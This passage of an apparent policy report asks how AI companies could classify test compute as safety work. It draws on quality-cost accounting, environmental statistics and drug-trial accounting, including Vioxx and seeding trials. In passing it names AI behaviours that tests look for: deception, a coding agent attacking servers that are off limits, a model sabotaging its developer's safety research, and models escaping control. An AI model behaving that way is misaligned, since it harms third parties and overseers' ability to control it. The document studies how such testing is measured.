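How benchmarks (E) are classified depends most on what the company does with the results. ASC 730 excludes market research and market testing from R&D, and the OECD excludes work done to promote sales. If a company reruns a benchmark only to make a chart for its launch post, neither would count the rerun as R&D.

### The cost of quality

Manufacturers also keep figures on testing for their own managers. In the 1950s two American quality experts, Joseph Juran and Armand Feigenbaum, persuaded companies to add up everything they spent because products were or might be defective. Their work led to a scheme with four categories of cost. Prevention covers work to keep defects from arising, and appraisal covers inspection and testing. Internal failure covers defects the company finds before the product reaches a customer, and external failure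 covers those it finds afterwards.

Evaluation and red teaming are appraisal costs. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is a prevention cost, and so is most of the planning for new tests. Retraining a model that fails a test is an internal failure cost, and by convention so is retesting it. Responding to an incident after launch is an external failure cost. The table shows GPU-hours for two releases by an imaginary company.

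| Category | Work | First release | Second release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Refusal training and other safeguards | 600,000 | 800,000 |
| Appraisal | Evaluations and red teaming | 900,000 | 900,000 |
| Internal failure | Retraining after failed tests, then retesting | 300,000 | 100,000 |
| External failure | Reproducing and fixing jailbreaks found after launch | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| Total | | 2,000,000 | 1,850,000 |

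For the second release, the company puts an extra 200,000 GPU-hours into prevention, and the model then needs far fewer repairs. The total falls by 7.5%. If the company reported the total as safety spending, it would appear to have done less for safety on the second release, even though it did a better job. A company with careless training and a lot of rework would appear to spend heavily on safety. Anyone who adds up safety compute should therefore list failure costs separately, even if they count some of them.

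Appraisal and prevention are harder to separate for AI than for most products. For example, attacks that a red team discovers can later be used to train the model. The usual practice would be to book the search for attacks as appraisal and the training as prevention, which works if the company logs the two separately.

Quality-cost figures include only what the company pays. Refunds and repairs count as external failure costs, but an injury to a stranger counts only if the company has to compensate the victim. Juran drew total quality cost as a curve with a low point, beyond which another dollar of prevention and testing saves less than a dollar of failures. A company that cared only about profit would stop there. If most of the harm from a misused model would fall on outsiders who can't sue, stopping there would mean too little testing for the public's good. The case for counting testing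 as safety investment is much stronger beyond the low point than before it.

### How environmental accounts handle mixed motives

Environmental statisticians have faced a problem much closer to the AI question. A factory may install cleaner equipment to protect a river, obey the law or save fuel, and the statisticians have to decide how much of the cost counts as environmental spending.

The United Nations' System of Environmental-Economic Accounting (SEEA) counts spending as environmental protection if its primary purpose is to prevent or reduce damage to the environment. A chimney filter counts in full because it has no other use. A new furnace that a company buys to save money doesn't count, even if it pollutes less. The filter still counts when the law requires it, because its purpose is the same.

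Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, uses an extra-cost rule for purchases with more than one purpose. If a company buys a cleaner furnace for €12 million when a comparable standard one costs €10 million, only the extra €2 million counts as environmental spending. Once the cleaner furnace becomes the standard model and no cheaper, dirtier alternative remains on the market, none of its cost counts. The OECD has a similar rule for R&D. For example, the first ship in a new line of icebreakers will also do ordinary icebreaking work, so only the additional cost of its experimental features counts as R&D.

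The choice of rule can greatly change how much computing an AI company reports as safety work. Suppose a company would use 500,000 GPU-hours anyway to test a model's coding skills for customers, and adds 150,000 to find out whether the model can use those skills to attack computer systems. If the company treats all this testing as one project, then under the main-purpose rule none of it counts as safety work if the stated purpose is a better product, and all 650,000 GPU-hours count if the stated purpose is safety. Under the extra-cost rule, 150,000 count in both cases. That makes the extra-cost rule harder to manipulate, provided that people can agree on what standard testing would have been.

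That baseline is easier to find for furnaces, which have a market price. It is also easier to observe than what a purely commercial company would do, which a strict test of additionality requires, because statisticians only have to ask what is normally available. But under this approach, safety spending seems to disappear as good practice spreads. If every company starts testing whether its models can help with biological weapons, an extra-cost rule based on industry practice would eventually count none of that testing as safety spending, even though it would still be protecting people.

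Firms' own environmental figures have not been very reliable. In *Estimating the Hidden Costs of Environmental Regulation* (2001), Joshi, Krishnan and Lave studied 55 American steel mills and found that each additional dollar of visible environmental cost came with another $9 to $10 hidden in other accounts. In *The Cost of Environmental Protection* (2001), Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih studied a wider range of manufacturing and found that an extra dollar of reported environmental spending raised total costs by about 82 cents, with a margin of error from roughly zero to more than $1.60. Reported figures may therefore greatly understate costs in one industry and somewhat overstate them in another.

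AI companies should find it easier to measure the compute itself, because their systems can log every job. But employees would still have to record what each job was for, and they could favor the answer that looked better.

### R&D and safety are separate questions

R&D rules classify tests by whether they help create something new, while environmental accounts classify spending by its purpose. A test run can be classified both ways, and one classification doesn't determine the other.

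| | Mainly to prevent harm to others | Mainly to improve the product for buyers |
|---|---|---|
| R&D | Building a new test of whether a model could help make biological weapons | Comparing candidate models on a new coding test |
| Quality control | Replaying known jailbreaks on every update | Checking that every update still avoids known factual errors |

A company can classify testing as R&D even when it must do that testing to sell its product. In comments to the Treasury on its research rules, Boeing argued that flight testing of the whole aircraft is non-discretionary, is an indispensable part of its research, and ensures that each design is safe. If Boeing is right, flight tests are R&D and protect passengers, but no one could sell an airliner without them. An AI company could likewise properly book every test of a new model as R&D while running only the tests it needs to bring the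 model to market.

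## How drug companies account for trials, safety monitoring and batch testing

Drug companies, like Boeing, must put a product through expensive tests before they can sell it. They are a useful comparison for AI because a drug goes through several kinds of test during its life, and companies record the costs in different parts of their accounts.

### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

Suppose an American company is developing a new painkiller. It first gives the compound to animals, often at doses far above what a patient would take, to learn which organs it damages and what dose is safe enough to try in people. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, requires this toxicology work before human trials.

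The trials then run in three phases. In Phase 1, researchers usually give the drug to 20 to 80 people to learn how the body handles it and which side effects appear as the dose rises. In Phase 2, they test whether it seems to relieve pain in a group of up to several hundred patients. In Phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing painkiller in several hundred to several thousand patients to find out whether its benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA reviews the results and decides whether the company may sell the drug, and for which uses.

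Drug companies report clinical trials as R&D. Merck's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to American investors, shows $15.8 billion of R&D in 2025 against sales of $65.0 billion. Merck expenses R&D costs as it incurs them, and Pfizer's *Form 10-K* for the same year describes the same policy. Amgen, another large American drug company, states that its R&D includes phase 2 and phase 3 programmes meant to win approval for a new drug or a new use. A bad result in these trials can make it illegal to sell the product, but the trials still count as R&D. An AI company therefore can't argue that a test is an ordinary production cost just because a release depends on it.

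Trials also test safety and efficacy together. In a phase 3 trial of the painkiller, doctors record both how much pain each patient feels and whether the patient develops ulcers, so any split of the cost between safety and efficacy would be arbitrary. The regulator needs both results because it weighs a drug's risks against its benefits, and might accept a risk in a cancer drug that it would reject in a headache pill.

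Before it sells the drug, the company must also show that its factory can make it consistently. FDA rules require this process validation, which normally means making several full-size batches and testing them more heavily than usual. The cost is harder to classify because it can depend on how confident managers are that the drug will be approved. Merck records some products made ahead of a launch as inventory, which is an asset, if it considers approval probable. A validation batch that the company expects to sell could therefore go into inventory, while the same batch of a drug with doubtful prospects would normally be R&D, even if the tests were identical.

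### Testing each batch

Once production starts, eCFR's *Testing and release for distribution*, a section of the federal drug regulations, requires a laboratory to check that each batch meets its final specifications, including the identity and strength of every active ingredient. The company must write down how it will take samples and how many units it will test, set acceptance criteria, and document how accurate its test methods are. If a batch fails, the company has to reject it, though it may reprocess the material and test it again. The company can release some short-lived radioactive drugs before their sterility tests are finished, because they would lose strength while waiting.

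The FDA enforces the rule. *Frequent GMP Violations in pharmaceutical Companies (1)*, an analysis of two years of the agency's warning letters, describes companies that released medicines without testing them against the final specifications. In many cases they had also skipped tests for microbial contamination.

Accountants normally treat batch testing, like other factory quality control, as a production cost. The cost stays in inventory until the drug is sold, then moves to cost of sales. Merck's cost of sales was $16.4 billion in 2025, but that figure also covers manufacturing and profits shared with partners, and the income statement doesn't show how much was spent on testing. Pfizer's policies on inventories and cost of sales don't mention batch tests.

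### Watching for harm after the launch

Trials miss some dangers because they involve too few people or end too soon. About 4% of new drugs are eventually withdrawn because of serious harms that trials did not detect, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*. American law therefore requires companies to report serious, unexpected side effects to the FDA within 15 days, and the agency can order new safety trials of a drug already on sale. But the reports are a weak safeguard because, according to the same paper, more than 90% of serious reactions go unreported, and the reporting system is bad at detecting harms that are common even without the drug, such as heart attacks.

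Amgen records safety trials of approved drugs as R&D, under the heading "Marketed Product Support". It is less clear whether companies record the cost of staff who collect and investigate reports of side effects as R&D or as a selling and administrative expense. The accounting policies of Merck and Pfizer don't specify.

Merck's painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, shows why the purpose of a test is a poor guide to what it will find. More than 80 million people took it between May 1999 and September 2004. Merck withdrew it after the APPROVe trial found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes for every 1,000 patients with no history of heart disease. Applying that rate to everyone who took the drug gives about 1.3 million extra cases. This is probably too high, because APPROVe patients took Vioxx daily for up to three years and many other people took it for much less time.

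APPROVe was designed to test whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the colon. Under Amgen's definition, it would have counted as R&D for a new use of an existing product. Its most important result was about safety, and nobody could have known that when the company approved the budget.

### Drug companies' accounts show no safety share

Merck's income statement has lines for cost of sales, selling and administration, R&D, restructuring and other items, but none for safety. Pfizer's accounting policies don't set out a safety category either. Amgen comes closest to reporting one. In his *Letter to Shareholders*, chief executive Robert Bradway divides the roughly $7.3 billion that the company spent on R&D in 2025 into early research, later-stage trials and marketed product support. Marketed product support would be a poor measure of safety spending, because it mixes safety trials with studies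 of the drugs' other characteristics and leaves out all safety testing before approval. These are only three companies, so another drug maker may publish a proper safety figure, but such figures are clearly not a standard part of drug companies' accounts.

Even if drug companies published the share of R&D spending that goes to safety, changes in total R&D expense could make it misleading. Merck's R&D expense fell from $30.5 billion in 2023 to $15.8 billion in 2025, largely because the 2023 figure included $11.4 billion for buying drugs that other companies were still developing. If Merck had spent a steady $1 billion a year on safety trials, its safety share would have risen from 3.3% to 6.3% without any extra testing. The share would fall in 2026, when Merck expects to add about $9 billion to R&D for one acquisition. Pfizer reports payments of this kind on a separate line, so the two companies'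 R&D totals aren't directly comparable.

Pfizer also subtracts some outside funding from its R&D expense. Two deals signed in 2025 with the investment firms Abingworth and Blackstone reduced the figure by $156 million that year, although the trials cost just as much. AI companies' figures could be distorted in similar ways. A large training run can double R&D compute, which halves the safety share if testing stays the same, and tests that a government institute runs on its own chips may not appear in the company's figures.

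### Marketing presented as research

Some drug companies have presented marketing as science. A seeding trial appears to answer a medical question, but its main purpose is to get doctors into the habit of prescribing a new drug. In *The ADVANTAGE seeding trial*, Hill, Ross and colleagues (2008) used Merck's internal documents to argue that a 1999 trial of Vioxx was a seeding trial.

The official aim of Merck's ADVANTAGE trial was to find out whether Vioxx was easier on the stomach than naproxen, an older painkiller. For three months, 600 doctors treated patients with osteoarthritis, 2,785 with Vioxx and 2,772 with naproxen, according to the trade magazine MM+M. Merck did not need ADVANTAGE to claim on the label that Vioxx was gentler on the stomach, because it was already running VIGOR, the trial the FDA had required for that claim.

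According to Hill and colleagues, Merck's marketing division designed the trial and handled the data, and the company hid the marketing purpose from patients, doctors and the ethics boards that reviewed it. *Bad seed?* (2008), an article written for members of such boards, quotes several of the documents. A form nominating marketing staff for an award listed one objective as "to accelerate uptake of Vioxx". The head of Merck's research laboratories called the study "intellectually redundant". Another employee wrote that it might be a seeding study, "but let's not call it that in our internal documents". Each doctor was supposed to enrol only about six patients, which is an inefficient way to collect data but a good way to introduce a drug to many doctors. NEJM Clinician reported that after the FDA approved Vioxx, Merck tracked how often the participating doctors prescribed it and a competing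 drug.

Merck rejected all of this. In an open letter quoted by the Pink Sheet's *Merck denys Vioxx seeding study claims*, it called ADVANTAGE a "double-blind, randomized, controlled clinical trial with a legitimate scientific purpose". Jonathan Edelman, a Merck scientist, said a medical department had designed the trial, the usual research committees had reviewed it, and nobody had yet compared the two drugs in ordinary doctors' offices. He said the head of research was criticising something else, and the employee who wrote about a seeding study didn't understand the term. Hill and some colleagues found the documents while working as paid consultants for people suing Merck.

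The documents are still strong evidence that marketing was a major purpose, though probably not the only one. The award form also mentioned gathering data that mattered to these doctors, and Hill himself said the science was sound. That makes ADVANTAGE the more instructive case for AI, because it suggests a well-designed test with a publishable result can still be largely a marketing expense. If Hill is right about the trial's purpose, an accountant could have argued for leaving it out of R&D, since ASC 730 excludes market testing.

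The second, cruder case is STEPS, a trial of the epilepsy drug Neurontin. The Hospitalist's *Subverting the Scientific Process* reports what Krumholz, Egilman and Ross found in 2011 when they studied documents on the trial. Parke-Davis, now part of Pfizer, recruited 772 doctors, many with little or no experience of trials, and limited them to about four patients each. The trial had no control group, and everyone knew which drug the patients were taking. Sales representatives recorded patient data, sat in on appointments and promoted Neurontin during them. One hospital's ethics board rejected the trial twice because its measures were too vague to support any scientific conclusion.

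The marketing department was more careful in measuring the trial's effect on prescriptions. It compared the participating doctors with a control group of neurologists outside the trial and found that only the participants were prescribing more Neurontin. Their prescriptions rose by 38% after an introductory briefing. All three authors had advised people suing Pfizer over the drug, one of them unpaid. Pfizer responded that Neurontin was safe and effective but did not address how Parke-Davis had run the trial.

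Both cases became public because lawsuits forced the companies to hand over documents. *Clinical drug trials in general practice* explains that without such documents, outsiders have to guess a company's intent from the trial's design. The paper examines a trial of the stomach drug esomeprazole. The trial had many features of a seeding trial, including about 400 doctors with a handful of patients each, but the paper could not prove what the company intended.

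An AI company could do something similar by running a test to produce an impressive chart for a launch and logging the compute as safety research. OpenAI used the forbidden-target test in its launch post for Astra, but that doesn't show that this happened, since a genuine test can also make good advertising. An auditor couldn't tell the difference from system cards alone and would need records made at the time of the test that show who asked for it, who received the results and what they planned to do with them.

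### Matching AI tests to drug tests

The table matches the six example runs to the closest drug tests. The last column shows where a drug company would usually record the cost.

| AI test run | Closest drug test | Usual place in the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| A: dangerous-capability evaluation without safeguards | Toxicology and early trials | R&D |
| B: search for new jailbreaks | Trying to crush or dissolve an opioid tablet designed to resist abuse | R&D |
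| C: tests for deception and other misaligned behaviour | Trials that look for side effects in conditions close to normal use | R&D |
| D: regression tests | Batch tests | Cost of sales |
| E: general capability benchmarks | Measuring efficacy in a trial | R&D, or selling expenses if the test only serves promotion |
| F: research to build new tests | Developing a new laboratory test | R&D |

A first dangerous-capability evaluation of a new model (A) resembles a trial because nobody knows the result in advance and a bad result can stop the release. Toxicologists give animals very high doses for much the same reason that OpenAI tested a version of Astra that doesn't refuse requests. Both want to know the worst the product can do before they consider normal use.

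A standard regression battery (D) resembles batch testing if the company has fixed the questions and the pass mark. A drug factory would have needed a written limit to settle whether a result like Astra's slight drop on harmless biology requests was acceptable. Without a limit, the test only gives managers information, and they can decide afterwards that the drop doesn't matter.

Since copies of a model are identical, the AI equivalent of a new batch is an update. If a drug company makes a major change in how it manufactures an approved drug, it needs the FDA's permission before selling the changed product. It must notify the agency of a moderate change and can list minor ones in an annual report. AI companies could likewise repeat the trial-like tests (A to C) after a major change to a model and run only the regression battery after a small one. It would be hard to agree on what counts as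 small, because a little extra training can remove a model's refusals.

### Where the comparison fails

Drug companies have much less freedom over their tests than AI companies do. They must write a protocol before a trial starts, the FDA can halt the trial if it is too dangerous, and the agency's own scientists review the data before the drug goes on sale. AI companies largely choose their own tests and decide what counts as a bad result. For example, OpenAI set its own warning level for Astra's virus test.

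A drug company that pays for a phase 3 trial is obeying the law, so an outsider can infer little from the cost about how much the company cares about safety. An AI company that voluntarily runs a demanding test may be doing more than its business requires, so its test has a stronger claim to be a safety investment. But nobody independent has confirmed that the test was the right one or that the company would have acted on a bad result. Drug companies ran seeding trials, which are marketing presented as research, despite ethics boards and a powerful regulator, and AI companies have fewer people checking them.

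The two industries also differ in who gets hurt. A drug's side effects fall mainly on the patients who take it, although opioids that patients resell and antibiotics that breed resistant bacteria can harm others too. Patients can sometimes sue, and doctors will stop prescribing a drug with a bad reputation, so the company has commercial reasons to test for harm. AI misuse can injure people who never bought the product, so the case for counting misuse tests as a normal product cost is weaker than it is for drug trials.

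This difference also makes AI testing easier to divide. A drug's benefits and side effects occur in the same patient, so one trial has to measure both. A model can benefit a programmer and endanger the victim of a cyberattack, and companies often measure the benefit and the danger with different tests. OpenAI can count the GPU-hours for its jailbreak search separately from those for its coding benchmarks, but Merck could not have separated the patients it used to test whether Vioxx worked from those it used to test whether it was safe. Drug companies therefore have a good excuse for not publishing a safety share, but AI companies don't have that excuse for most of their tests.

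## Criteria for deciding which test runs are safety work

Since AI companies often test a model's benefits and its dangers separately, someone with access to the records can sort most test runs one at a time. There are six plausible criteria for counting a run as safety work:

- Stated purpose: the company ran the test to make the model safer.
- Who is protected: the test protects third parties as well as customers.
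- Commercial motive: a purely commercial developer would not have run it.
- Legal duty: no law requires it.
- Power to stop a release: a bad result can delay, restrict or stop the launch.
- Lasting knowledge: the test teaches something about safety that is useful beyond this product.

Each of them sorts some runs sensibly and others absurdly.

### Stated purpose

Most people think of purpose when they talk about investing in safety, and environmental statisticians also classify spending by its main purpose. This criterion is easy to apply because whoever starts a run can add the reason to the job log.

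The weakness of judging test runs by their stated purpose is that companies write their own reasons. Merck gave its ADVANTAGE trial a respectable scientific aim, but the trial still looks largely like marketing. A stated purpose can also be true but too broad to separate safety work from product work. On its Transparency Hub, a website about its safety practices, Anthropic lists red teaming, pre-release testing and a certificate for its AI management system under the same heading, "Risk Assessment and Mitigation". All three probably reduce risk, but the certificate also appeals to corporate buyers.

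A run's purpose is a useful criterion only if someone recorded it before the run and in narrow terms. "Safety testing" is too vague for an auditor to check, unlike "Find out whether the model can help a novice grow a virus, and hold the release if it scores above 0.75."

### Who the test protects

A market will tend to produce too little testing to protect people who aren't customers, because they can't pay for protection or switch to a competitor as customers can. That is a good reason to reserve the word "safety" for tests that protect them.

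Lawmakers have listed the main dangers to third parties. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model might do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly lists four risks: these same weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

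However, many harms affect both customers and third parties. If a coding agent attacks a server that was off limits, the server's owner suffers, but the customer who deployed the agent may get the blame. Manipulation is even harder to classify because the people a chatbot manipulates are usually its users. A rule that counted only tests for harm to third parties as safety work would make manipulation tests a product cost, although the EU's code of practice lists manipulation alongside biological weapons. The code also names false statements and unreliable performance as possible sources of large-scale risk, so a company could use it to justify counting almost any quality test as safety work.

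### The commercial-developer test

This criterion counts as safety work only the testing beyond what a hypothetical profit-driven developer with the same models, customers and legal duties would run. Its advantage is that a developer can't increase its total by relabelling routine tests. A carmaker could call its brake tests "safety research", but they wouldn't count because every other carmaker would run them too.

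The imaginary developer runs a test only if it expects the test to save it more money than the test costs. Suppose a test uses $2 million of compute and lowers the chance of a serious incident by 0.1 percentage points. If the incident would cost the developer $1 billion in lawsuits, repairs and lost sales, the test saves it $1 million on average, so it doesn't run the test. If the incident would also do $20 billion of damage to people who could never recover the money, the test saves them $20 million on average, but the imaginary developer still doesn't run it. A company that runs the test is giving up profit to protect others.

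Now suppose the developer has a turnover of $50 billion and the incident would also bring the EU AI Act's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models, which is 3% of turnover, or $1.5 billion. The average saving rises to $2.5 million, and the purely commercial developer runs the test. The test therefore no longer counts as a safety investment, even though it protects the same people as before. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* puts California's maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, which would add only $1,000 to the average saving.

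Customers' demands and the company's reputation work in the same way. The law firm Fisher Phillips advises employers to ask AI vendors whether they comply with SB 53, so a company that skips its assessments could lose contracts. A developer that markets itself as careful also has more to lose from a public jailbreak than one known for taking risks. The same jailbreak search could therefore count as a product cost at the first company and a safety investment at the second, unless whoever classifies the runs uses one baseline for the whole industry.

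The biggest problem with this criterion is that, applied strictly, it counts less testing as safety work as regulation improves. The table shows GPU-hours of testing for third-party risks at an imaginary company before and after a strict new law.

| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| All testing for third-party risks | 1,000,000 | 1,100,000 |
| What a purely commercial developer would run | 400,000 | 900,000 |
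| Extra effort | 600,000 | 200,000 |

The company tests 10% more, and its competitors now have to do most of the same testing. But the company's measured safety investment falls by two-thirds. A legislator who judged the law by that figure would conclude that it had backfired.

Total testing effort and extra effort, meaning testing beyond what the law or the market would have forced on the company, are useful for different purposes. Someone who wants to know whether a model was tested enough before release needs to know the total, regardless of why the company paid for it. Someone deciding whether to trust a company's promises, or whether its managers would protect the public at the expense of shareholders, needs to know the extra effort. Testing the company would have had to do anyway counts only toward the total, so there is no need to argue about whether it is "really" safety work.

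It is still very hard to estimate how much testing a company does beyond what commercial pressure would produce. Comparing the company with its competitors gives a rough guide. When California passed SB 53, the legislature found that the major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks, but that not all developers were reporting enough to protect the public. This suggests that commercial pressure alone had not brought every developer up to the level of the leaders, but the evidence is weak because a company with less capable models may have less to test. An analyst can reasonably estimate a range for the extra effort in a company's whole testing programme, but would mostly be guessing about individual runs.

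### What the law requires

The case for using legal duty as a criterion is that a company deserves no special credit for obeying the law, and that it is easier to check what a statute requires than to guess what a hypothetical developer would do. These legal duties have grown quickly since 2025.

SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The framework must explain how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, use outside testers, and review the results before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. The law doesn't specify any tests or set a minimum amount of compute. The California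 Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill's approach as "very light-touch".

The EU is more demanding. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an online copy of part of the AI Act, providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, which covers red teaming. The European Commission's *Recital 114* adds that this should happen in particular before a model first goes on the market. Companies can meet these duties by following the code of practice, though the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that they may choose another method. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have all signed the code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

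The code's testing rules are in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signatories run light evaluations at chosen points throughout a model's life and a full assessment at least before it goes on the market. In the full assessment, they must use strong elicitation, test their safeguards against jailbreaks and, in most cases, bring in independent evaluators. Testers must have "adequate compute budgets", including enough for long runs and repeats. They must also have enough time. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests, whereas Apollo Research had access to Astra for three days.

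Signatories must also report to the EU's AI Office what resources they gave their testers, so officials may learn more about test compute than the public does. The office can now act on what it learns. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request access to a model, fine the provider, or ask the provider to withdraw the model.

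The American framework is formally voluntary. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and to design a framework under which developers can give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House finalised the framework in August but did not disclose the document or the testing metrics. The framework was still unpublished in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that even which models it covers was unclear. Outsiders therefore can't tell what testing companies are expected to do.

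Refusing to take part could hurt a developer's business. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the public market, and two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is now voluntary in name only. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reaches much the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026). If they are correct, a purely commercial developer would cooperate to protect its launch date, so taking part reveals little about a company's commitment to safety.

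Under these rules, a large developer that sells its models in Europe can no longer present its decision to run dangerous-capability evaluations, jailbreak searches or loss-of-control tests as voluntary. It can still claim credit for testing beyond the minimum regulators would accept, but it would have to show what that minimum is. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* acknowledges that California and New York already require developers to test their models and publish a summary of the results.

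Anthropic's use of two separate documents also helps distinguish required tests from voluntary ones. Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary. Both cover biological and chemical weapons, so a single run can satisfy a legal duty and a voluntary promise. The voluntary policy also has a threshold for models that automate AI research, which the Transparency Hub doesn't list among the compliance framework's risks. A test for this ability is easier to classify as voluntary, although the EU's code directs signatories to consider it as a possible source of risk.

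Legal duty is a poor criterion for deciding what counts as safety work. A biological-weapons test protects the same people whether or not a law requires it. The absence of a legal duty doesn't show that a test is safety work either, since no law requires companies to check whether a model writes good poetry, and that check has nothing to do with safety.

SB 53 also has a perverse effect because it makes each company comply with its own framework. A company that promises more testing makes more of its testing a legal duty, while one with a vague framework can still call the same runs voluntary. The office of Senator Wiener, who sponsored the bill, said the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments".

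The EU's code has a similar effect over time because it requires evaluations that are at least state of the art. If a company invents a better test this year, it and its competitors may have to run that test next year.

### Whether the result can stop a release

A company that lets a test result stop a release puts revenue at risk, which is better evidence of safety work than a statement of good intentions. Signatories of the EU's code may proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Otherwise they must take steps such as withholding or restricting the model, add protections, and assess it again. An auditor can check whether the company set the threshold for stopping the release before it saw the result, and whether the people who could stop the release received the result in time.

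However, ordinary defects stop launches too. No sensible company would release a new model that couldn't write working code, but that doesn't make a coding benchmark safety work. The criterion also excludes research on new tests, because such research rarely determines whether a particular model is released. And a company can easily satisfy the criterion by setting a threshold so high that no model is likely to reach it.

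### Whether the knowledge lasts

Safety research is valuable largely because it helps with later models, as Gan's simulations illustrate. A company can reuse a new method for detecting deception many times, and other companies can use it too if its inventors publish it. On this view, the first run of a new test is an investment, but by the tenth run the test has become routine work.

But the tenth run might find a dangerous model and prevent a disaster, even if it teaches researchers nothing new about testing. Researchers also can't easily predict what a run will teach them. A Merck drug trial on growths in the colon, for example, revealed a risk of heart attacks. Some of what researchers learn from a test may make models more capable. A hard biology test shows engineers what their model can't do yet, and they can then train it to do better. Some proposed rules would therefore exclude from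 safety work anything with a capability benefit.

A practical criterion is to count a run as safety work if its planners wrote down what they hoped to learn and someone could reuse the method or finding on a different model.

### Harm before release

METR argued in January 2025 that a powerful model can do harm before any release. This undermines the comparison with crash tests and drug trials, which assumes that most of the danger begins when customers get the product. METR adds that training is harder to undo than a release. A company can withdraw a model from the public or stop its staff from using it, but the weights remain worth stealing.

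METR prefers to compare AI to research on dangerous pathogens and to nuclear technology, where society requires strong security long before anyone deploys the results. By that comparison, a test during training looks more like a leak check at a virus laboratory than a crash test. The laboratory has no customers, and the check mainly protects people who live nearby.

This is a good reason to count tests run during development and before wide internal use, rather than using the launch date as the boundary of safety work. It is also a reason to treat a decision to withhold a model from the company's own staff as seriously as a decision to delay a launch. OpenAI's alignment tests of Astra, which could prevent wide use inside the company, would count even if OpenAI had never sold the model.

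But METR's argument is about who might be hurt, and it doesn't show that companies test for selfless reasons. A developer would lose its lead if its weights were stolen, and an AI agent that sabotaged research would waste the developer's money. A purely commercial company would therefore do some of this testing. Engineers also test models during training to see whether the training is working, so running a coding benchmark early doesn't make it safety work.

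Since METR wrote, the law has also begun to cover models' internal use and development. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The EU's code covers a model's whole life, including its development.

Besides more testing, METR asked companies to forecast what future models will be able to do, secure the weights, monitor internal use and tell the public more. A company could report a large compute figure for testing just before a launch and still neglect the other four.

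### Applying the six criteria

The table applies the criteria to the six example runs. A "Yes" is always a reason to count the run as safety work. The entries are judgements about typical runs at a large developer that sells in California and the EU.

| Run | Safety is the stated purpose | Protects third parties | Commercial developer would skip it | No law requires it | Can stop a release | Lasting safety knowledge |
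|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: dangerous-capability evaluation without safeguards | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| B: red teaming of the safeguards | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| C: tests for deception and other misaligned behaviour | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| D: regression tests | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| E: general capability benchmarks | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
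| F: research to build new tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

No run has the same entry in every column. The legal duty column is the least helpful because it favours regression tests over tests for biological weapons.

Red teaming of the safeguards (B) is the hardest case. If a criminal used a jailbreak to attack a hospital, the patients would suffer most, but the developer would also face bad headlines and perhaps an order to withdraw the model. Business customers benefit from the red teaming too, because a bank that puts a chatbot on its website doesn't want visitors to jailbreak it. The same hours spent searching for jailbreaks protect all of them, so the developer can't use its logs to work out how many hours were for the hospital and how many were for the bank.

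The case for counting a dangerous-capability evaluation (A) as safety work is stronger than the case for red teaming, even though their entries are identical. Testers run the evaluation on a version of the model that has no safeguards and that the company doesn't plan to sell, and the typical customer gains nothing from learning how well that version answers questions about viruses.

General benchmarks (E) can have serious safety consequences even when they are run for other reasons. Under the EU's code, a company doesn't need independent evaluators for a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible or harmless differences. A high score sought for marketing can therefore trigger outside testing. But the company would have run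 the benchmark anyway, so the safety use takes no extra compute. Only additional runs should count as safety work, such as repeating the benchmark with stronger elicitation to see whether the model has crossed a risk threshold.

Tests for misaligned behaviour (C) vary in how much they benefit customers. OpenAI's forbidden-target test protects other people's computers and also reassures customers who want an agent that stays within its limits. A test of whether a model would sabotage its developer's safety research is much less useful to customers.

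Research on new tests (F) fails only one criterion, the power to stop a release. Making that criterion a requirement would exclude F, which has the best claim of any run to be safety work.

### A decision order

The criteria work best in sequence, with the easily checked facts first. Someone classifying a run can take these steps:

1. Separate the run. Count only the compute that the test added. If the logs show parts with different purposes, classify each part as its own run.
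2. Find the reason that someone recorded before the run. If there is no record, or it mentions only product quality or marketing, the run is a product cost.
3. Decide who would be hurt if nobody ran the test. If the answer is only customers, it is a product cost. Users whom the model might manipulate count as third parties here, because they can't judge that risk when they buy.
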